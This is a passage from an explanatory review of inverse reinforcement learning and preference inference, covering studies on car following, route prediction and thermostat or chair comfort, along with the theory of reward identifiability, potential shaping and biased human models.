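Cruise control has a simpler task because it never changes lanes. In *Personalized Car Following for Autonomous Driving with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) learned the gap a driver likes to leave at each speed. They recorded everyday driving in Michigan and California with a prototype Lexus whose radar measured the distance to the vehicle ahead.

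Their reward function gives a score to every combination of speed and gap, in steps of 0.5 m/s and 0.5 m. It contains no separate weights for comfort or safety. Maximum entropy IRL fits these scores to the recorded driving. For each speed, the program then picks the gap with the highest score:

desired gap at speed v = the gap g that maximises r(v, g).

An ordinary feedback controller speeds the vehicle up or slows it down to hold that gap. The learned preference is a single curve of gap against speed, so an engineer can inspect it easily.

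Zhao and colleagues tested the controller on the road data by replaying three recordings of the car in front. In all three, it reproduced the driver's speed and gap better than a standard car-following formula with fixed settings. In the best case, its error in the gap was 36.5% lower than the formula's (16.9% compared with 26.6%). In another recording, its error in the gap was still 51.5%, compared with 71.1% for the formula.

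People used the learned cruise control only in a driving simulator built with a video game engine. Three people supplied the training data by driving manually in the simulator in clear daylight, at night and in fog. They then supervised the cruise control and pressed a pedal whenever they felt uncomfortable. A fourth person gave only a short sample of driving, and the program selected the existing reward function that gave that sample the highest score. The table shows how much of a 200-second trip each driver spent overriding the controller.

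| Driver | Learned reward function | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5% | 18.5% |
| B | 1.5% | 17.4% |
| C | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| D, using another driver's reward function | 2.2% | 33.5% |

The machine did act on its estimate here, and the drivers interfered much less. But the test involved four people in a simulator and used preferences learned there, so it doesn't show that preferences learned on the road would satisfy drivers on the road. Driver D, the fourth driver, also complicates the case for personal models, having overridden a borrowed reward function about as rarely as the others overrode their own. Much of the improvement may have come from following the car ahead as a human would, or from offering a few styles to choose from, rather than from fitting each individual.

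Driver A's preferred gap was smallest in daylight, larger at night and largest in fog. The curve learned in fog also had an irregularity around 20 m/s. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to imperfect driving in poor visibility. Sparse data at that speed could also have caused it, because the program takes the best-scoring gap at each speed separately.

### Millions of trips in Google Maps

A car that learns from its own driver may have only minutes of relevant data, while a navigation service has far more. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to hundreds of millions of trips on a road network of similar scale. Route choice suits the method well because the map gives the alternatives at every junction and the trip shows which one the traveller took.

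Planning is the hard part at this scale because each change in the weights alters the best routes across the whole map. Barnes and colleagues compressed the road network and divided the work by region. Their program also calculates the probabilities of different turns for only a limited number of steps, then assumes that travellers follow the best route. Raising the limit makes the model of travellers more realistic but takes more computation.

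With the learned reward function, the suggested route matched the one people took 16% to 24% more often. These are relative gains, so if half the suggestions had matched before, 58% to 62% would match afterwards. This was again a test of prediction, and it concerned travellers in general because the trips did not identify who had made them. People who avoid motorways and people who seek them out contribute to the same reward function, and the service cannot work out from any number of anonymous trips which kind of person is asking for directions.

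### What chairs and thermostats reveal about comfort

In an office in northern California, 38 people used chairs with built-in heating strips and fans between April and October 2016. For *Personal comfort models* (2018), Kim, Zhou and colleagues recorded each chair's settings every 20 seconds and asked the occupants three times a day whether they wanted to be warmer, cooler or neither. The final dataset had 4,743 entries covering chair use, the time, the indoor and outdoor climate, the ventilation system and clothing.

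Kim and colleagues used supervised learning, not IRL. In supervised learning, a program is given examples with the right answers and finds patterns that predict those answers. Here the answers came from the survey, and chair use helped to predict them. The researchers built a separate model for each of 34 people, leaving out four who had always answered that they wanted no change.

The researchers report a median accuracy of 0.73, against 0.51 for standard comfort models. Accuracy here measures how well a model ranks moments, not the share of its predictions that are correct. Given one moment when a worker wanted to be warmer and another when they did not, a model scoring 0.73 would rate the first as the more likely time to want warmth about 73% of the time. The researchers calculated this score for each of the three answers and averaged the results. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a model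 that always gives the same answer, however often that answer is right.

The standard models did nearly that. The office was mild, at 24.3 °C on average, and the models usually predicted that nobody wanted a change. They are designed to predict the average comfort of a large group, so they may still be useful for designing a building, but the comparison shows that they are poor at distinguishing one person's good and bad moments.

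The 0.73 figure is also slightly inflated because it uses the best of six algorithms for each person. The best single algorithms had a median of 0.71. Individual results ranged from 0.58 to 0.96, and for two of the 34 people a standard model did better than any of the personal ones. The researchers split each person's answers at random into training and test halves, so answers from the same week could fall in both, whereas models used in a building would have to predict answers from future weeks.

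Chair use was nevertheless informative. Models using it alone scored 0.69 on average, and adding all the other information raised this by only about 0.04. Unlike a shared thermostat, a chair records what one identifiable person does. But the models still needed survey answers to learn what the chair use meant, and took an average of 64 to settle. Because occupants pay nothing to run the chair, its settings may show when they feel cold, but not how much they would pay to be warm.

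Thermostat overrides at home come closer to that trade-off, because the occupant usually pays the bill. Kane and Sharma studied when people make these overrides. In the 1,410 homes with one reported occupant, people changed the thermostat by hand 0.9 times a day on average. The researchers compared the size of each override with the time since the previous change in the setting. In the heating season, half of the 2 °F (1.1 °C) increases came within 28 minutes of that change, and half of the 8 °F (4.4 °C) increases came within 15 minutes.

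Electricity companies could use such a curve when they adjust customers' thermostats to reduce demand at busy times. Kane and Sharma cite a Massachusetts pilot in which up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour adjustment, but only 10% did so during a three-hour one. The curve alone could not have predicted those percentages, because it describes how quickly people overrode the thermostat if they did so, and leaves out everyone who put up with the temperature.

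The curve also doesn't show why people acted. Kane and Sharma assumed that every override was meant to improve comfort, but about 43% of those in the heating season reduced energy use. Some of the people who made them may have been too warm, while others may have wanted to save money. A reward function with separate weights for warmth and cost could represent both motives. To estimate those weights, a program would also need data from evenings with different heating prices.

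In *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024) separated occupants into an "Average" and a "Tolerant" type and modelled their overrides with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an action change with the circumstances. For a choice between two actions, logistic regression uses the same formula as the Boltzmann choice rule, so it would fit the five evenings in the heated room exactly as well as IRL does.

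IRL explains the odds by assuming that the occupant is weighing two degrees of warmth against one euro. The five evenings of data cannot confirm that explanation, and an electricity company that only needs to predict how many people will override an adjustment next week may be better off without it.

### Estimates that controlled a real home

A few systems have gone beyond prediction and acted on their estimates of what people want. *Data-Driven Estimation of Occupant Thermal Preferences from Air Conditioner Control Behavior* (2026) describes a trial in which a neural network learned each household's preferred temperatures from the use of its air conditioner. The system then chose the setting itself, using less energy than manual control while keeping occupants about as satisfied. The trial covered only four homes and did not use IRL.

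| Study | How it learned | Who or what used the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | IRL | Nobody: offline prediction of recorded drives |
| Wen and colleagues | IRL | Nobody: offline prediction of recorded gaps |
| Siebinga and colleagues | IRL | Simulated drivers in recorded traffic |
| Zhao and colleagues | IRL | A simulated car in replayed road traffic; separately, four people in a driving simulator |
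| Barnes and colleagues | IRL | Nobody in the reported test: offline prediction of routes |
| Kim and colleagues | Supervised learning | Nobody: offline prediction of survey answers |
| Kane and Sharma | A statistical curve | Nobody: offline description of overrides |
| Kaspar and colleagues | Logistic regression | Nobody: a model of overrides |
| The 2026 air-conditioning trial | Neural network | Air conditioners in four homes |

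The exercise study that used Observational Repeated IRL also counts as offline prediction, because the robot's estimates did not change what it offered people. None of the IRL studies in the table used a learned reward function to control a real car or building.

In the air-conditioning trial, too, the designers decided the central trade-off between comfort and cost. The network estimated the range of temperatures each household liked, and the system always chose the warmest, which needs the least cooling. The equivalent in the heated room would be to always choose 19 °C for an occupant who accepts anything from 19 °C to 21 °C. That would save €1 an evening, but if θ is 1.19, the occupant would lose comfort worth €2.38 and be €1.38 worse off each time. This loss can be calculated from the weights of a reward function, if the program has inferred them correctly, but not from a range of acceptable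 temperatures.

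## Different preferences that produce the same behaviour

A controller can get the weights of a reward function wrong even with unlimited observations. Suppose it has observed the heated room for so long that it knows the exact raise rate, 73.1% when the extra heat costs €1. Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data of this kind would single out one reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies this question by assuming that the observer knows both the person's policy and the physical system perfectly, so any remaining uncertainty is not due to sampling error.

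Even if people always act optimally, their behaviour leaves a great deal of doubt about what they want. An all-zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities and fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) therefore treats finding one reward function that fits as trivial, and aims to find all of them. In the heated room, the Boltzmann choice rule excludes the zero reward, since someone with no preference would raise the heat on half the evenings, but other reward functions still fit perfectly.

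### Rewards that cancel out over time

Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing the behaviour it produces. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The person receives a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on the next step. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

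(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every potential except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total for every policy changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Under the Boltzmann choice rule the probabilities stay the same too, since the value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s).

The usual heated-room example can't show the effect because the room is back at 19 °C every evening. Suppose instead that the house is well insulated, so a room heated one evening is still at 21 °C at the start of the next. The occupant can then enjoy the extra two degrees for free, or pay another €1 to have the room warm the following evening too. Let θ = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 2 for the warm room and 0 for the cold room.

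| Start of the evening | Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | Leave | 0 | 0 |
| 19 °C | Heat | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| 21 °C | Leave | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 21 °C | Heat | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0.8 |

The last column describes an odd person who loves turning up the heat but gets nothing from a room that is already warm. This person would heat the room exactly as often as the real occupant, so nobody could tell the two apart using records from this house.

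The difference is harmless as long as the occupant stays there. If the price triples, both columns fall by €2 in the rows where the occupant heats, so they still predict the same behaviour. But if the occupant moves to the original room, which cools to 19 °C overnight, they will heat it on 73% of evenings, while the shaped rewards predict 94%. If the price then triples, heating is worth −€1 to the occupant but €0.80 according to the shaped rewards, so a controller using them will heat the room and waste €1 an evening. The extra €1.80 represented warmth on the following evening, which this room does not provide.

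Using the shaping formula would have avoided this mistake. The bonus depends on the next state, and in the new room the next evening never starts warm, so the controller would never award it. Cao and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with the proof that shaping in this form preserves the best policy in every physical system. The mistake arises when a program estimates one reward for each state and action, because that estimate includes the average bonus under the old conditions. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car that learns rewards this way from city traffic could fail on country roads.

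Under the Boltzmann rule, with β, γ and the physical system all known, shaping is the only ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of one number v(s) per state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and gives the states those long-run values:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the possible next states).

The insulated house has four unknown rewards, but behaviour determines only two independent probabilities, one for each starting temperature, so two numbers remain undetermined. One is a constant added to every reward, which never affects a choice. The other, which misled the controller, is the difference in value between a warm room and a cold one.

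Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward for each action the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function fits the recorded behaviour perfectly but does not explain why the person behaves that way.

### What a change of price reveals

The formula above requires β, which a controller seldom knows. In the usual heated room, the raise rate depends only on the product β(2θ − 1). Three quite different occupants can therefore look the same at a price of €1:

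| β | θ | Raise rate at €1 | Raise rate at €2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.731 | 0.622 |

The occupant in the second row cares less about warmth but chooses more consistently, while the occupant in the third row cares more about warmth but chooses less consistently. Their behaviour differs when the price doubles from 1 to 2 euros. At a price of p euros, the log-odds of raising the heat are β(2θ − p), so each extra euro lowers them by β. If the raise rate drops from 0.731 to 0.269 when the price doubles, the log-odds have fallen from 1 to −1, so β = 2 and θ = 0.75.

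In theory a rise of one cent would work equally well, but the three rates would then be 0.729, 0.727 and 0.730, and any real record would be too short to distinguish them. Cao and colleagues likewise note of their own results that observing people under two sets of conditions helps little in practice if the conditions are nearly alike, because small errors in the estimated policy then become large errors in the reward.

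A controller doesn't always have to identify the occupant. One that takes the better action should heat the room for all three at any price below €1.50 and for none of them above €3. A wrong guess can do harm only between those prices. At €2, a controller that assumes θ = 1.5 when the truth is 0.75 wastes 50 cents an evening, and the opposite mistake leaves the occupant €1 worse off.

This calculation assumes that β is the same at both prices. People may be more attentive when heating is expensive, and observations at two prices cannot show whether they are. Observations at a third price can at least expose the problem. The model predicts that the occupant in the second row will raise the heat on half the evenings at €1.50, so a rate of 70% would mean that the model is wrong.

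### Separating present rewards from future ones

The move corrected the shaped rewards in the insulated house, which a price change would not have done. In the original room, the next evening is the same whatever the occupant does, so their choices depend only on the immediate reward. A raise rate of 73.1% means that reward is 1, not 2.8. The controller can then use the record from the insulated house to work out how much the occupant valued starting the next evening warm.

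Cao and colleagues prove the general result that a reward function is identifiable up to a constant if an observer sees it at work in two physical systems that differ enough. The systems differ enough when adding a constant is the only shaping that fits both records. Two different discount factors can serve the same purpose, since someone who cares less about the future has less reason to warm a room in advance. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two or three experts who differ in their physical systems or discount factors. Both papers assume that everyone observed has the same reward function, which is reasonable for one occupant who moves house but doubtful for two occupants who differ in patience and probably in many other ways.

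A program can learn even more about the reward if it can set the conditions itself. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a program that can choose any physical behaviour for the system can recover as much of the reward as theory allows after a small number of experiments. Because a real system, such as a house, can't be rebuilt for each experiment, they also consider a program limited to a fixed list of environments.

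A deadline can replace the second environment. Suppose the occupant will move out of the insulated house on a known date. On the last evening they have no reason to warm the room for the next one, so their choice again reveals the immediate reward. Their choice the evening before then shows how much they value starting the last evening warm. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this succeeds for systems without chance events, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to systems with them. The reward function must stay the same until the end, and the person must be able to reach every state in the same number of time steps. Walking breaks the second condition. Someone who keeps walking has to alternate left and right steps, so a preference for left steps would never change what they do.

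One can also assume that rewards depend only on the state, as in the proof for adversarial IRL. This leaves fewer unknowns, and recorded behaviour can sometimes contradict the assumption. In the insulated house, heating always leads to a warm room the next evening, and leaving the heating off always leads to a cold one. If rewards depended only on the state, the occupant would heat equally often whether the evening began at 19 °C or 21 °C. The occupant actually heats more often when the room is cold, so no state-only reward function fits.

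### The economists' version of the problem

Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers what people value in order to predict how they would respond to untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past sales are of little use for predicting how people would behave under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what buyers want and used those estimates to simulate alternative policies.

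Rawat and Rust, whose 2026 survey connects this literature to IRL, trace the negative result to several papers from 1993 onwards. Choices reveal only the differences in long-run value between actions, and those differences mix present rewards with future ones. Economists usually address this by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Knowing one reward per state fixes the one free number per state in Cao and colleagues' formula.

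This remedy works only if the anchor reward is correct. In the original room, a researcher can safely set the reward for leaving the heat alone to 0, because only the difference between the two actions matters. In the insulated house, 0 is wrong even though leaving the heat alone costs nothing, because in a warm room it also provides two free degrees. Setting both "leave" rewards to 0 produces exactly the shaped column in the table above, including the misleading 2.8. Those rewards fit the record perfectly, so the researcher can't detect the error from the data.

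Some predictions hold even when the anchor is wrong. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that certain changes have the same predicted effect under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. A new price in the insulated house is one such change. They also report that models of this kind have predicted accurately in real tests. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted one to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

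Economists can also assume that they know the reward and infer people's beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used the players' serves to infer what they believed about their chances. The researchers could not have inferred both the beliefs and the goal from the same serves.

### When the way a person plans is also unknown

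All these results rely on a known rule connecting what people want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where this rule is unknown. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any R, at least one planner produces the observed policy, namely the planner that ignores R and always returns that policy.

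An occupant could dislike warmth, enjoy paying for it, and pick the worse action as reliably as the ordinary occupant picks the better one. Their reward for heating is −(2θ − p) and their rationality parameter is −β, so the two minus signs cancel. They raise the heat exactly as often as the ordinary occupant at every price, so the experiment that separated the three earlier occupants can't distinguish these two. A controller that used the contrary occupant's reward to serve the ordinary occupant would leave the room cold whenever the ordinary occupant wanted it warm.

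Nobody would believe in such a person, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the explanation for being too complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Reversing two signs takes hardly any code, so the contrary occupant is about as simple as the ordinary one.

Some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are simpler than realistic ones. For example, the person might want nothing and be built to behave this way, or might want, at every moment, only to do whatever they then do. Both explanations require only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic one must also specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, so a program that ranks shorter explanations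 higher will tend to choose an absurd one.

The proofs hold for any programming language in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic accounts are longer. They support this with evidence that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person over time, which suggests that these judgments contain information the behaviour lacks.

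They argue that the result is no reason for despair. People often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Modest assumptions are enough to identify the occupant's preferences in the heated room. Assuming that the occupant prefers to pay less, other things being equal, rules out the contrary occupant. If β is also positive and constant, two prices are enough to find θ. Most engineers would readily accept the first assumption but would be more careful about the second.

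Armstrong and Mindermann also consider examining how a decision was made. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If a program played like Alice, we could tell which explanation was right if its code showed whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but a human brain isn't labelled in this way. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand would help, but interpreting her play would still require assumptions about people.

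The argument is therefore only a small problem for a heating controller with sensible assumptions. But better prediction cannot justify those assumptions, because a model of the contrary occupant predicts behaviour just as well. They have to be based on something else, such as asking people or knowing how people usually behave.

### Choosing a simple reward, or keeping them all

Once the planner is fixed, simplicity becomes useful again. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) assume the exponential choice rule and allow the reward function to change during a task. This makes the ambiguity worse because every time step adds its own unknown reward values. They look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their program works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as a single reward function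 can explain it and starting a new period when none can. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes.

The other assumption is that the rewards at every time step are combinations of the same few features, which may be unknown. The program puts the rewards for each time step in a column of a table and looks for a table of low rank, meaning that all the columns are combinations of a few basic ones. Finding the lowest rank exactly is too hard, so the program minimises a standard substitute, the nuclear norm.

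In a small simulated grid, a traveller's attraction to two places, home and water, varied over time. The low-rank method recovered both features from the traveller's exact policy. The researchers then changed the grid by adding either walls or cells that were hard to leave. In both cases, the learned rewards led to nearly the same behaviour as the true ones and did better than two earlier methods. This is encouraging for transfer, but the simulated traveller did have two features, as the method assumes. The search for the fewest changes found all five changes in every test when given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories, but only about one on average when given 200,000 trajectories.

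A more cautious program keeps every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. This group of reward functions, called the feasible set, can also allow for people's mistakes without the Boltzmann rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. Each limit becomes a set of linear constraints on the rewards, and the program keeps the reward functions that satisfy everyone's constraints.

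Take the original five evenings, with four raises at €1, and suppose that the occupant's choices cost them at most 20 cents an evening on average. If θ is above 0.5, their mistake was the one evening without heat, so

0.2 × (2θ − 1) ≤ 0.2, and therefore θ ≤ 1.

If θ is below 0.5, the mistakes were the four evenings with heat. Then 0.8 × (1 − 2θ) ≤ 0.2, so θ is at least 0.375. The feasible set runs from 0.375 to 1.

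The set depends heavily on the limit of 20 cents. Maximum entropy IRL estimated θ as 1.19 from the same evenings, which would make the average loss about 28 cents. If that estimate is right, the set excludes the true value of θ. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' guarantees likewise require that the stated limits never exclude the true reward function.

If the limits on people's errors are correct, more data can only shrink the set of possible rewards. They prove that a new person's behaviour is certain to shrink it if that person visits situations the others did not and the limit on their errors is tight enough. The people observed don't have to behave close to optimally. However, a reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues need further rules to avoid choosing it. In the heated room example, the formula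 rules it out by counting each euro of cost as a loss of one unit of reward.

Suppose that over another five evenings at €2 the occupant raises the heat once, with the same limit on mistakes. Those evenings are consistent with values of θ from 0.5 to 1.125, and the two records together narrow the range to 0.5 to 1. With the first record alone, the better action at a price of 90 cents was uncertain. Now heating is worthwhile at that price for every value in the range, so the controller can act without an exact value of θ. Above €2, leaving the room at 19 °C is better for every value. At €1.50, the occupant could gain or lose up to 50 cents from the extra heat, so the controller needs more evidence.

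## Errors in the assumed model of the person

Many people believe that a higher thermostat setting heats a room faster. In an ordinary system, the furnace runs at a constant rate, and the thermostat only switches it on and off. Someone who believes this and wants the room at 21 °C may turn the dial to 25 °C, meaning to turn it down later. A controller that assumes people set the thermostat to the temperature they want will infer that this person wants 25 °C.

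Some people believe that a higher thermostat setting heats the house faster, which *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) calls the valve theory. A Michigan man whom Kempton interviewed compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. From interviews with twelve people and two small studies by others, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the theory. In *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats* (Pritoni, Meier and colleagues, 2015), 39% of 192 US respondents agreed that a higher setting heats the house faster. The respondents were workers on an online task site, so they may not represent the country. About 36% also believed that turning the heating down at night or in an empty house uses more energy than leaving it constant. An occupant with that belief might keep the room at 21 °C all night to save money, and a controller would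 infer a strong preference for warmth.

The valve theory can quickly distort the estimate of θ. Suppose that each extra degree costs 50 cents, as before, that β = 1, and that the controller's model assumes the occupant is choosing among 19, 21 and 25 °C. One evening at 25 °C then multiplies the odds of θ = 1 against θ = 0 by 24. If the occupant was really choosing between 19 and 21 °C, and set 25 °C just to reach 21 °C faster, the evening should multiply the odds by only 2.72.

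The setting an hour later is better evidence, unless the occupant has forgotten to turn the dial down. Even a deliberate setting of 25 °C can be temporary. Kempton points out that when someone comes into a cold house, their clothes and the walls are still cold when the air reaches its usual temperature, so they may be more comfortable if the air briefly gets warmer than usual.

A person with a false belief may still choose sensibly. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and IRL researchers usually assume people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs about the results of their actions. The occupant who sets 25 °C fits that description. The controller's model is wrong because it treats the occupant's beliefs as correct.

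### Inferring beliefs and temptations along with preferences

One remedy is to infer a person's beliefs and biases along with their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this with Bayesian inference, using a joint posterior over all three.

For the thermostat, suppose that 39% of occupants hold the valve theory, that all of them want 21 °C, and that half of them turn the dial to 25 °C to get there. Suppose also that 5% of the other occupants set the dial to 25 °C because they want that temperature. Out of 1,000 occupants, 195 then set 25 °C but want 21 °C, and about 30 set 25 °C and want it. An occupant who sets 25 °C is therefore more than six times as likely to want 21 °C as 25 °C. Apart from the 39%, these numbers are invented, and a real controller would need evidence for them.

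Evans and colleagues also model temptation, through hyperbolic discounting. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. In the paper's main example, a "naive" person, who doesn't foresee such changes, sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

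Including temptation in the model can change the preference a program infers. In one test, a simulated person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model with temptation assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they were almost evenly split. As with the dots in the mazes, agreement with human judges does not show that the inference is right.

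Heating a room involves a similar temptation, because the occupant enjoys the warmth immediately but pays for it later. Suppose the bill arrives after 30 days and k is 0.1 per day, so a cost of €1 feels like 25 cents when the occupant sets the thermostat. Their choice then depends on a reward of 2θ − 0.25 instead of 2θ − 1. If they raise the temperature on four evenings out of five, the implied θ is 0.82, not the 1.19 inferred when discounting is ignored. At a price of €2, a controller using the lower estimate would leave the room at 19 °C, while one using the higher estimate would heat it.

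The lower estimate depends on a judgment about which of the occupant's wishes should count. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted values as the person's preferences, so they treat giving in to temptation as a mistake. That seems right for their example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit, but it is less obvious for someone who is cold this evening and will be mildly annoyed by a bill next month.

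### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A perfectly rational occupant would be hard to learn from, because at a price of €1 they would raise the heat every evening whether θ was 1 or 2. An occupant who follows the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1 would raise it on 73% of evenings if θ was 1 and 95% if θ was 2, so the system could estimate θ from how often they fail to raise it.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with eight kinds of bias, including noisy choice, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They gave the program the exact kind and strength of each agent's bias and had it infer the agent's goals. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the program learned more than it did from a rational agent, given enough data, though other strengths made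 learning harder.

Their driving example shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much they value speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot. Using the far-sighted driver's actions, the program typically gave the true reward function, one of four candidates, a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess, compared with about 50% using the short-sighted driver's actions.

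The benefit disappears if the program has the wrong model of the agent. When Chan and colleagues assumed that every agent followed the Boltzmann rule, the inferences could be worse than if the program had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted agent may head for a small reward nearby because it never considers a larger one further away. A program that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that the agent values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

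An approximate model of the bias often did better than the Boltzmann rule, even if it had the right kind of bias at the wrong strength or the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness. This is encouraging for designers of cars and heating controllers, who may know that people are short-sighted but not by how much. However, these results come from simulated agents with one bias each. Chan and colleagues chose simulation because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one, and because real people have a mixture of biases.

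### Teaching mistaken for ordinary behaviour

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently in order to teach it. An occupant might turn up the heat on a mild evening to teach the controller that they like a warm room. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a "literal" person, who just pursues their own goal, with a "pedagogic" one, who chooses actions that inform the robot about that goal.

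Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, given that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on each half the time, whereas a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement.

| Robot's assumption | Probability that grass is allowed | Error if the assumption is wrong |
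|---|---|---|
| The person is literal | 1/3 | Too unsure: a pedagogic person on the pavement means that grass is forbidden |
| The person is pedagogic | 0 | Too certain: a literal person may take the pavement anyway |

Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, the second error, expecting a literal person to teach, is at least as harmful as the first, taking a person who teaches literally. A robot that assumes a literal person does at least as well with a literal person as any other robot could. A person who teaches this robot does at least as well as one who doesn't, because otherwise they would not teach. The robot that assumes a literal person therefore does at least as well with a person who teaches as a robot that expects teaching does with a literal person.

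They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with coloured tiles, some of which cost them points. In half of the conditions, people were asked only to score well, and in the other half they were also told that a learner would watch. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching from ordinary players did worse than one that made the reverse mistake. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that didn't expect teaching did slightly better than the one that did, although that difference was not statistically significant.

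One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot designed for pedagogic teachers fell to 90%, while that of the literal robot hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, since the first robot was still more accurate in the simulation. Real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

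A better description of people's behaviour does not always fix such a problem. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example that works equally well for heating. A thrifty occupant chooses 19 °C twice and 21 °C once. A warmth-loving occupant chooses 21 °C twice and 25 °C four times. The first model matches those frequencies exactly, so each type chooses 21 °C a third of the time and the program cannot use that setting to tell them apart. The second model wrongly has the warmth-lover choosing 21 °C two-thirds of the time. It predicts the settings less well, but with it the program infers from 21 °C that the occupant is probably the warmth-lover, which is right on two of the three evenings when 21 °C is chosen. If the program starts with even odds, the second model gives the true types a higher combined probability over the nine evenings, 0.148 against 0.125.

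The worse model does better here because its error offsets an error in the prior. The prior gives even odds, but six of the nine evenings come from the warmth-lover. With odds of two to one in favor of the warmth-lover, the accurate model would do just as well. An engineer who tests a model of the person only by how well it predicts actions could miss this kind of interaction between errors.

### Limited foresight and effort in shared control

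When a person and a machine steer together, each has to anticipate the other. Suppose a car is 1 m from the centre of its lane. The driver corrects the position by h metres and the assistance by r metres, and the cost they share is

(1 − h − r)² + h² + r²,

where the first term is the remaining error and the other two are effort. A driver who ignores the assistance minimises the cost with r = 0, which gives h = 0.5. The best response of the assistance is then r = 0.25. A driver who expects that response needs to contribute only 0.375, and further rounds of this reasoning bring both contributions towards one third. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning, where k counts the rounds.

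An IRL program can mistake a lack of foresight for a preference. Suppose the driver does not anticipate the assistance and steers 0.5 m, but the program assumes that they expected the assistance to contribute 0.25 m. To explain the extra steering, the program has to halve the weight on the driver's effort, from 1 to 0.5, which understates how much steering bothers them. If the program leaves out effort altogether, it infers that the driver wanted to be at the car's final position, 0.25 m from the centre.

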